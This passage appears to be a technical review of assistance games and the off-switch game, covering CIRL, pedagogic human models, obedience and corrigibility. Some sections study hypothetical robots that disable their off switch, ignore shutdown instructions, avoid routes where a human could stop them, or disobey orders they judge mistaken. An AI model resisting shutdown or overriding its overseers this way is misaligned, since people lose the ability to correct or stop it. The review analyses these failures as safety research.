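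The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states and that it can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the game. Some optimal robot policy therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it currently assigns to each θ.

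Part of the difficulty has moved into the coordinator's choices. At every step, the coordinator chooses one of |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules for the human and one robot action. With four actions per player, it has 256 × 4 = 1,024 options when there are four recipes and 262,144 when there are eight.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-round example to show that acting like an expert can be a mistake. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first round, the human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. In the second, the robot, working alone, makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

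The robot learns nothing more once it starts work, so it should plan for the average θ under its belief, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. Fifty of each is worth 50 for any θ, and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The robot should therefore make 50 of each when its average lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of the more valuable item.

An expert acting alone makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the human is acting alone then concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, the first round is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round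 to gain 4.1 in the second.

Making staples in both rounds yields a reward of 92(1 − θ), and making a mixture in both rounds yields 51. The two rewards are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, the human should make one of each. A robot that expects this pattern responds to each signal as it did before, so neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the two strategies are in equilibrium.

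Teaching also works on a robot that expects an isolated Boltzmann-rational human, as long as the assumed β is not too low. At β = 1, two staples lower the robot's average for θ to about 0.35, which is still below 4/9, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the robot assumes a β below about 0.34, it discounts the evidence so heavily that its average stays in the middle range and it makes 50 of each whatever the human does. Someone who cares only about staples then gets 52 instead of 92.

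### Teaching on a grid

The example has only three possible lessons. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the simulated human an approximate teaching rule and tested the rule on a navigation task. The human steers the robot across a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and has to earn reward by itself. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, which measure closeness to certain points on the map.

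The noise in this experiment comes from the robot's side. The robot runs maximum-entropy IRL, so it interprets the demonstration as the work of an isolated, noisily rational person, although neither simulated human fits that description. One is an expert who takes the path with the highest reward. The other is a teacher who picks the path τ that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, φ_θ is the list the robot would expect on average from someone whose true weights are θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. The teacher works out what the robot's model predicts for a person with these goals, then looks for a single path that resembles the prediction. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot on the map and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The teacher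 also visits the second-best area.

Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the teacher did better than the expert on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate (its regret), the error in the estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour predicted from the estimated rewards and from the true ones. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. All the demonstrators were programs, and the teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret its demonstrations, so the experiment shows how much teaching can help but not whether people teach this way.

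A follow-up experiment varied λ, the paper's symbol for β in the robot's model, with the teacher giving the demonstrations. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When λ is near zero, the robot expects random behaviour under every θ and learns nothing. When λ is very large, it expects only the best path, and because many values of θ share the same best path, the teacher cannot show the robot which one is true. Assuming some noise lets more paths convey information about θ. The teacher made no random errors, so the best λ was not an estimate of how careless the human was. A designer could reasonably choose the β that best lets a person communicate, which might differ from the one that best fits the person's behaviour.

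### Fixing the human's policy

The game becomes much simpler if the human's policy does not react to what the robot plans or believes. For each possible θ, the probability of each human action in each state is then known, so the robot can treat the human as part of its environment. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants for larger tasks, credits Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which it calls an assistance POMDP. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the human's actions provide evidence about it. The equivalence holds for any fixed policy, including a Boltzmann-rational one.

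Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a version of this problem before CIRL, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their "hidden-goal MDP", a person with a secret goal takes turns with an assistant, and the person's policy is part of the problem's definition and "need not be optimal in any sense". Although this policy is given, they prove that planning is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning in POMDPs generally. This holds even when every action has a single certain result, because a person who acts at random can supply all the uncertainty that the environment lacks.

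Fern and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule only as a first guess about how the user will act. Their assistant treats the rule's predictions as a set number of past observations, then adds the user's actual choices. If the rule gives two actions probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and the designer counts this as ten observations, the assistant starts with counts of 8.8 and 1.2. If the user then takes the second action ten times in a row, its estimated probability rises to 11.2/20, or 0.56. A wrong β, or a habit that the rule does not predict, therefore matters less as the assistant observes more. The assistant can make this correction only because it learns at the end of each episode which goal the user was pursuing.

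In one experiment, 12 graduate students fetched objects from a grid of 49 rooms, each with a door on every side, while an assistant opened doors in advance. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions users needed by 55 and 51 percent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent. The savings were still about half when users took roundabout routes.

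A robot can do harm if it never corrects a wrong assumption about how a person chooses. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. A robot that assumed these people already knew their preferences, and that their only mistakes were occasional and random, sometimes left them worse off than having no robot at all.

### A noisy teacher

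Fixing the human's policy in this way leaves out teaching, since a teacher's choices depend on what the robot currently believes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, kept the noise and dropped the isolation. They cite Luce's choice rule and use its Boltzmann form, but they apply it to a different value:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)).

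Q is now the value of an action to the team when the robot's belief is b, rather than its value to a person working alone, as in the IRL of the previous section. It therefore includes the benefit of a better-informed robot. Fisac and colleagues call a person who chooses actions using this Q pedagogic. A robot that expects to be taught and interprets actions accordingly is pragmatic, a term from the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

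The definition is circular because Q depends on how the robot will interpret each action, that interpretation depends on how likely the human is to take the action under each θ, and that likelihood depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for values of all three that are consistent with one another, and compute them one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the game.

The test is a cooking game in which the robot does not know the recipe. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot thinks salad is more likely. The human takes the same actions with each of two robots, including waiting on the second turn. One robot expects the human to act as if cooking alone, so it learns little from the wait and fails to work out the recipe. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the human must want soup.

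With four recipes, the simulated teams succeeded this often:

| Human's choices | Isolated human, IRL robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

Teaching made a large difference once the human was reasonably careful. But each robot in the table had the kind of partner it expected, so the figures don't show what happens when the robot is wrong about its partner.

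Fisac and colleagues also note that more than one set of values can be consistent. If the human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the natural code works, but so does the reverse if both players use it. CIRL's optimal pair avoids this problem by assuming that the players agreed on a code beforehand. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues drop this assumption and let the two players learn over many rounds. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, and compare them with the best pair of policies the players could have chosen in hindsight.

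Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games faster to solve and allowed for more kinds of human error. Their algorithm also works backwards from the end. Each robot plan it evaluates specifies how the robot will respond to each human action, so the algorithm can compute what each action is worth to the human under each θ and use those values to predict the human's choice. It then has to search only over the robot's actions, and not over every rule that a coordinator might give the human. On a cooking problem with three recipes, the time fell from 394 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds. The prediction can use any rule that turns the values of actions into probabilities, and Malik and colleagues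 give Boltzmann rationality as an example.

They also tested robots paired with humans who didn't behave as the robot assumed. The table shows how often the team made the right recipe out of four. The columns show the robot's assumption and the rows show how the simulated human behaved, with "noisy" meaning Boltzmann-rational.

| Actual human | Robot expects perfect teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects perfect, isolated human | Robot expects noisy, isolated human |
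|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect, isolated | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy, isolated | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The last column is the standard model in IRL. It is the best assumption when it is true, by 7 to 12 percentage points, but it costs over 20 points when the human is teaching. A robot that expects an isolated human who makes no errors does as well with a teacher as the robots that expect one. In this game, then, isolation alone did no harm, and the trouble came from combining it with noise. A likely reason is that a robot that expects slips takes a deliberate signal for one. (Small gaps in the table mean little. In the third row, the robot with the correct assumption scores below one with a wrong assumption, which should not happen except by chance.)

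Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 people, most of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with both a CIRL robot and an IRL robot. The CIRL robot did clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer". Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both.

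### Is it safer to expect a teacher?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to expect a teacher and get someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse. They call a person who is just doing the task "literal", and they also use the term for a robot that expects such a person.

In their example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and wants to find out whether walking on grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both stay on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot that sees someone walk on the pavement lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot (another name for a pragmatic one) lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass.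 If the person was in fact literal and grass was allowed, the pedagogic robot is now certain of something false. A literal robot that watches a teacher is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that the payoffs have the same order in every game where the players share a reward. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot's best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Writing U for the shared payoff,

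U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when paired with R₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. If the robot's score in the grass example is one minus the squared error of its probability that grass is allowed, the four averages are 1, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.75. A literal robot averages at least 0.83, while a pedagogic robot can average as little as 0.75. The theorem does not imply that literal robots are better overall, since a pedagogic robot is still the best partner for someone who teaches. A designer would have to consider how common such people are.

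Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone was told to reach the goal and that they would earn a bonus for points. One group was also told that another person would watch their demonstration and then play a similar grid, and that their own bonus would also depend on that person's points. People in this group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

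Both robots used Boltzmann models. The literal robot assumed that people's actions follow the value of the task, while the pedagogic robot added a bonus for actions that raise a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, when people were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the reward function correctly slightly more often than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

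Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90 percent, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. The participants also thought they were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently.

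Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks. There are two goals and three behaviours. The first behaviour occurs only with goal 1, the third only with goal 2, and the second with both. In nine observations, one model gives the data four times the probability that the other does, yet it gives the true goals a probability of only 0.125, against 0.148 for the other. (The paper prints a slightly different expression for the second figure, with one factor of 2/3 too many.)

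The example is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The better predictor matches the observed frequencies exactly, and does worse at inference only because the robot assumes that the goals are equally common when goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations. The other model's error happens to offset that assumption. Still, a model can predict behavior worse without inferring goals worse. A model that is wrong about which foot someone starts walking with will predict badly, but its inferences will not suffer if the habit is the same for every goal.

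### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot also has a fault, because there are some goals a person cannot get it to pursue. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the human places the third, and the robot places the last. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

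Let b be the robot's initial probability for the squat shape. An isolated human with a very high β who wants the squat shape always puts the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the squat shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the maximum, because a lower β makes the side block weaker evidence and the result smaller. If b is 0.2, the robot can reach at most 0.33, so it judges the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the squat shape is no longer possible. So whenever b is below 1/3, the robot finishes the tall shape whatever the human does, and no assumed β changes that. Lazarski and Fisac call this incorrigible, meaning the person cannot correct the robot. The same limit applies to the literal robot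 on the pavement, which started at b = 1/2 for "grass is not allowed" and could reach at most 2/3.

The ceiling appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. If the goals have k and m best actions, one observation can raise the odds of the first goal by a factor of at most m/k. A robot with time to watch could see several such actions and add up the evidence, so the problem is worst when it has to act soon. Lazarski and Fisac's example also leaves out speech and unusual actions, such as putting a block far from the others. They expect an unusual action would make a robot lose confidence and stop.

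Their remedy builds the robot's model of the human in levels. The example below uses b = 0.2 and a noise level of β = 1 for the imagined robot.

1. H0 is the isolated Boltzmann-rational human, taken at very high β.
2. R1 is a robot that expects H0. It is also Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes picks the worse option. After a side block it adds another at the side 34 percent of the time. After a top block it adds another on top 12 percent of the time.
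3. H2 is a human who expects R1. Each correct block earns one point and each wrong block loses one. For someone who wants the squat shape, a side block is worth 0.68 on average and a top block −0.24. For someone who wants the tall shape, a side block is worth 1.32 and a top block 1.76.
4. R3, the robot that actually gets built, expects H2. Since only people who want the squat shape now prefer a side block, it takes a side block as a request for that shape.

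If H2 is also Boltzmann-rational, the probability R3 assigns to the squat shape after a side block approaches one as H2's β grows. In this example, that probability passes one half when β is about 2.75.

The remedy relies on H2 imagining a robot, R1, that sometimes makes mistakes, because those mistakes give H2 a reason to choose one action over the other. R3 itself does not act at random. If R1 never made errors, it would finish the tall shape every time, so H2 would have no reason to prefer either action under either goal, and R3 would learn nothing more than R1. As R1's noise shrinks, H2's reason to prefer one action weakens, and when b is below 1/3, H2's β has to grow exponentially to compensate.

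Lazarski and Fisac prove that these four levels give an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable. In these games, each goal has its own set of best signals for H2, with no overlap, and sending the signal does not reduce the team's reward. A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Many games will fail the check. A game with two actions, for example, can pass only if it has at most two goals. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since it has infinitely many values of θ and only three signals, and the human at θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the right one.

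The block game also obeys Milli and Dragan's ranking. With b = 0.2 and nobody making random errors, the team builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot succeeds with everyone who wants the tall shape and fails everyone who wants the squat one, however hard they try to teach it. Among people who want the tall shape but don't know the pragmatic robot's code, half start at the side, so the robot fails them. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is still preferable even when its model of people is inaccurate, because it responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. This is a good argument for someone who uses the robot every day, since they may learn to put the top block on first after one or two wrong shapes. Milli and Dragan's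 advice looks better for visitors who use the robot only once and have no chance to learn this.

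## The off-switch game

People can correct a robot by switching it off, but a robot with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is unsure what a person wants would leave its off switch working. They found that it would, provided the person doesn't make too many mistakes, and they used the Boltzmann-rational human model to work out how many mistakes the person can make before this stops being true.

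### Act, ask or switch off

The game is a small assistance game about a single proposed action. The human knows the action's utility U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act without asking, which yields U (disabling the off switch counts as this);
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either lets it go ahead, yielding U, or presses the switch, yielding 0.

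Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of utility U go ahead. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U] on average. Without the human, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching off, so its gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so π(U)U equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive, because deferring avoids the bad cases that acting would allow and keeps the good ones that switching off would lose.

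The theorem holds no matter how confident the robot is. A robot that is 99 percent sure its action is good still gains a little from asking, because a rational human will stop it in the other 1 percent of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the classical result that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of U.

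The human's choice has to depend on U for this to work. If a lightning strike switched the robot off with a fixed probability, waiting would yield some fraction of E[U], which is never better than both acting and switching off. The robot also has to be uncertain. If it knows that U is positive, deferring changes its expected utility by −U(1 − π), which is a loss whenever the human might press the switch. If it knows that U is negative, the change is Uπ, which is a loss whenever the human might approve. A robot that is certain of U therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, which would make deferring harmless for a certain robot however badly the human chose. The definition of Δ gives the order used here.)

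### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. To study cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult, they let the human approve the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

This is Luce's rule for two options with rewards U and 0, although the paper cites neither Luce nor Ziebart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "a very simple kind of suboptimality" and note that real decision-making is complex and hard to model.

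Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a stack of old papers. It estimates a 75 percent chance that its owner will be glad they are gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +1, and a 25 percent chance that the owner needs some of them, in which case it is worth −2. Throwing them out without asking yields 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on average. The table shows what the robot gets by asking different owners.

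| Owner | Approves if U = 1 | Approves if U = −2 | Average utility of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 12% | 0.49 |
| β = 0.2 | 55% | 40% | 0.21 |
| β = 1, undervalues the action by 3 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| β = 1, overvalues the action by 3 | 98% | 73% | 0.37 |

At β = 1, the owner makes quite a few mistakes, but asking is still worth nearly twice as much as acting. At β = 0.2, asking is worth less than acting, so the robot throws out the papers without asking. Asking and acting are worth the same when β is about 0.29.

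The same result follows from what the robot would conclude if the owner pressed the switch. When E[U] is positive, Δ equals the probability of a press times −E[U | press], so the robot defers only if a press would make it expect negative utility from the action. At β = 1, a press lowers the probability that the papers are rubbish from 75 to 48 percent, and the expected utility of throwing them out falls to −0.57. At β = 0.2, the probability falls only to 69 percent, and the expected utility is still +0.08. The robot would therefore regard the press as probably a mistake, so it does better by acting without deferring to the owner.

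The last two rows show systematic errors. An owner who undervalues the action by 3 treats a utility of 1 as −2, perhaps because of an exaggerated fear of losing something important. This owner stops the robot 88 percent of the time when the papers are rubbish. A robot that wrongly assumes unbiased noise at β = 1 defers because it expects 0.49 from asking, but it gets 0.09, which is less than the 0.25 it would have got by acting. An owner who overvalues the action by 3 reduces the average payoff less, and asking remains better than acting. But this owner approves the action 73 percent of the time when the papers are needed, so asking does little to protect them.

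So the first owner's bias makes the robot too deferential, at least as judged by expected utility. Someone designing an off switch might accept this, since the papers can usually be thrown out tomorrow but not recovered afterwards. The game includes such differences only if the designer puts them into U.

### How much uncertainty is enough

For their second theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any smooth function f that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

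E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

This works because the slope of the normal density at u is −(u − μ)/σ² times the density. Setting f = π shows that deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′], where π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U. The next step is to subtract what the robot could get without deferring.

1. If μ is at least 0, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The gain from deferring is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]).
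2. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The gain is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π].

In the first case 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human presses the switch, and in the second E[π] is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Each is the probability that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. Calling this event a correction, C, gives a single formula for both cases:

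Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

(The proof sketch in the paper also exchanges the cases, but its final formula is correct.)

The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were independent of U. When μ is 0, the second term is 0, so the robot defers to any human who is on average more likely to approve better actions.

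The derivation requires the robot's belief about U to be normal and the human's policy to be a smooth function of U, but that function doesn't have to be logistic. For example, suppose the human misjudges U by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is −0.02 and the robot acts. If the belief's standard deviation is 2 instead, Δ is +0.32 and the robot defers. The formula also applies to a systematically biased human, provided the robot knows about the bias.

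The logistic form enters only when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret E[π′]. The slope of the logistic curve is βπ(1 − π), so

E[π′] = βE[π(1 − π)].

The average of π(1 − π) measures how unpredictable the human's decision is, and β measures how closely that decision follows U. A human who presses the switch almost every time, or at random, gives the robot little information. As β approaches 0, Δ approaches −|μ|/2, because a human who chooses at random overrules the robot's best guess half the time.

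Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test how extra uncertainty affects a robot. Each customer gave the robot a noisy indication of U. When the robot treated this indication as less reliable than it was, it had a stronger incentive to defer but produced lower average utility. Utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot cannot tell which action is worth proposing.

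### Other kinds of noise

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered the normal belief and the logistic human unrealistic, and replaced both. They treat a human who makes a mistake as a rational player who has the opposite utility function on that occasion. Their analysis needs only five numbers: the probability p that U is at least 0, the average utilities e₊ and e₋ of good and bad actions, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly about each. Deferring is then worth

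p r₊ e₊ + (1 − p)(1 − r₋) e₋.

The first term comes from good actions that the human approves and the second from bad actions that the human fails to stop. (The theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct factor.) The robot should ask the human rather than act when the harm prevented by correct refusals is greater than the benefit lost through mistaken ones. For the owner with β = 1, the harm prevented is 0.44 and the benefit lost is 0.20. At β = 0.2 the figures are 0.30 and 0.34, and for the owner who undervalues the action they are 0.50 and 0.66.

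This analysis shows that the problem is how many mistakes the human makes and how much utility they lose, whatever process produces them. However, the five numbers are not sufficient for every human policy, contrary to what Wängberg and colleagues claim. The formula multiplies the average utility of good actions by the average rate of approval, which is correct only if the human is equally reliable about slightly good and very good actions. The Boltzmann-rational human is more reliable about very good ones. If a good action is worth 1 or 10 with equal probability and β = 1, the approved actions contribute 5.37 on average, while the formula gives 4.76. The formula therefore understates the value of deferring to someone who gets the important decisions right, and the tendency to do so is one of the more plausible features of the Boltzmann rule.

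Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is counterintuitive to model a human as sometimes trying to minimise utility. With only two options, this makes no difference to the calculation, since the worse option is the only possible mistake. They also object that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these to estimate the human's utility function, proposes something new, and then decides whether to ask the human.

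Benavoli and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the utilities, as Thurstone did in 1927, instead of the Gumbel noise that gives the logistic rule. They also model a human who makes no random errors but cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. The main conclusions hold under both changes. A robot never has a reason to avoid a rational human's supervision, and it will defer to a noisy human only if it is uncertain about the human's utility function. The exact form of the noise does not seem to matter much for this part of the theory.

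How the robot represents its uncertainty matters more. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, robots that kept a probability distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred. Although both kinds of robot had incomplete evidence, a robot that kept only its single best estimate treated it as certain and never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues compare this robot to an ordinary neural network that makes predictions without measuring their uncertainty, and recommend against building assistants that way.

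Asking may also carry a penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. In the example of the old papers, asking the owner with β = 1 is worth 0.24 more than acting, so the robot will not ask if the penalty for interrupting the owner is greater than 0.24. Benavoli and colleagues find that with any such penalty, a robot certain of the human's utility function will never defer, even to a perfectly rational human. They suggest that people who value their off switch shouldn't penalise robots for asking.

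### Obeying orders

With an off switch, the human can give only one order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human can order any action, over many rounds, and the robot decides each time whether to obey. The human is Boltzmann-rational, and the robot uses IRL to infer the reward's feature weights from the orders it has received.

The best robot again plans for the average of the weights under its current belief. Milli and colleagues prove that it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order, and that it is fully obedient only if the human is rational. With a noisy human, it eventually learns the weights and follows only correct orders. A noisier human increases what the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the robot also takes longer to learn when to disobey.

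These results assume that the robot's model is correct. Milli and colleagues first consider a robot that has the wrong β. The best robot may then act differently, because β determines how heavily it weighs orders against its prior belief. But a robot that ignores its prior and uses maximum likelihood, picking the reward weights that make the observed orders most probable, takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. β cannot be separated from the scale of the reward using the orders alone, so a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights and doesn't change which action looks best.

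In the old-papers example, at β = 0.2, the owner presses the switch with a probability of 60 percent if they need the papers and 45 percent if not. After a press, a maximum-likelihood robot therefore concludes that the owner needs the papers, as it would at any β above 0. The best robot also takes into account its initial 75 percent confidence that the papers are rubbish, so it would obey at β = 1 and disobey at β = 0.2. Milli and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood may be the safer choice, even though it is not optimal when the model is right. They also prove that, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, a maximum-likelihood robot obeys the human's first order whenever any robot of this type would.

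A missing feature is more serious. If a robot believes that its owner either likes or dislikes heat, with each extra degree worth the same amount, it can never regard the medium setting on a heater as the best choice. A person who likes heat should choose high, and one who dislikes it should choose low, so the robot will treat an order for medium as a mistake. In simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 0.5, robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but did better than a fully obedient one.

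Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect when a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period of ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first. If its model is adequate, it should almost always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, it keeps obeying after the trial. This improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They advise building robots that err on the side of obedience until the models are better. They acknowledge that people are not noisily rational, and the theorem about a wrong β doesn't cover systematic errors.

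### When the robot is wrong about the reward

The check relies on the robot recognising what the human has ordered. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose programming treats two different actions as the same. The human always recommends the better action, but the robot always carries out the worse one. Because the robot cannot distinguish the two actions, it appears to predict the human perfectly and passes the check. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

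Carey's main example is a sign error in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because no information about θ could make the safe action look better. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses lower the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

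Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. The theorem for rational humans still holds, but it guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if the robot thinks the action might be bad, which the sign error rules out.

Carey's human chooses the best action with a probability of at least 99 percent and otherwise chooses at random, so the mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann rule. A more accurate noise model would not fix the sign error. But noise does matter when Carey changes the example so that the robot must obey any shutdown instruction it receives. The game is then worth 0.9 to the human, who can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. But if the robot can take a route on which the human has no chance to give the instruction, the faulty robot takes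 it. In the robot's model, nobody would rationally want to shut it down, so its only reason to take that route is to avoid a mistaken instruction.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates another problem. If the reward is large, the robot shuts itself down even when its reward function is correct. If the reward equals what it would have received by continuing, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises its total reward. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program has serious errors, and says it seems quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. Carey is therefore criticising reliance on uncertainty alone, and assistance games could include other safeguards.

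Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a related objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) introduces it with an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and might ask about it, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips. More generally, a robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

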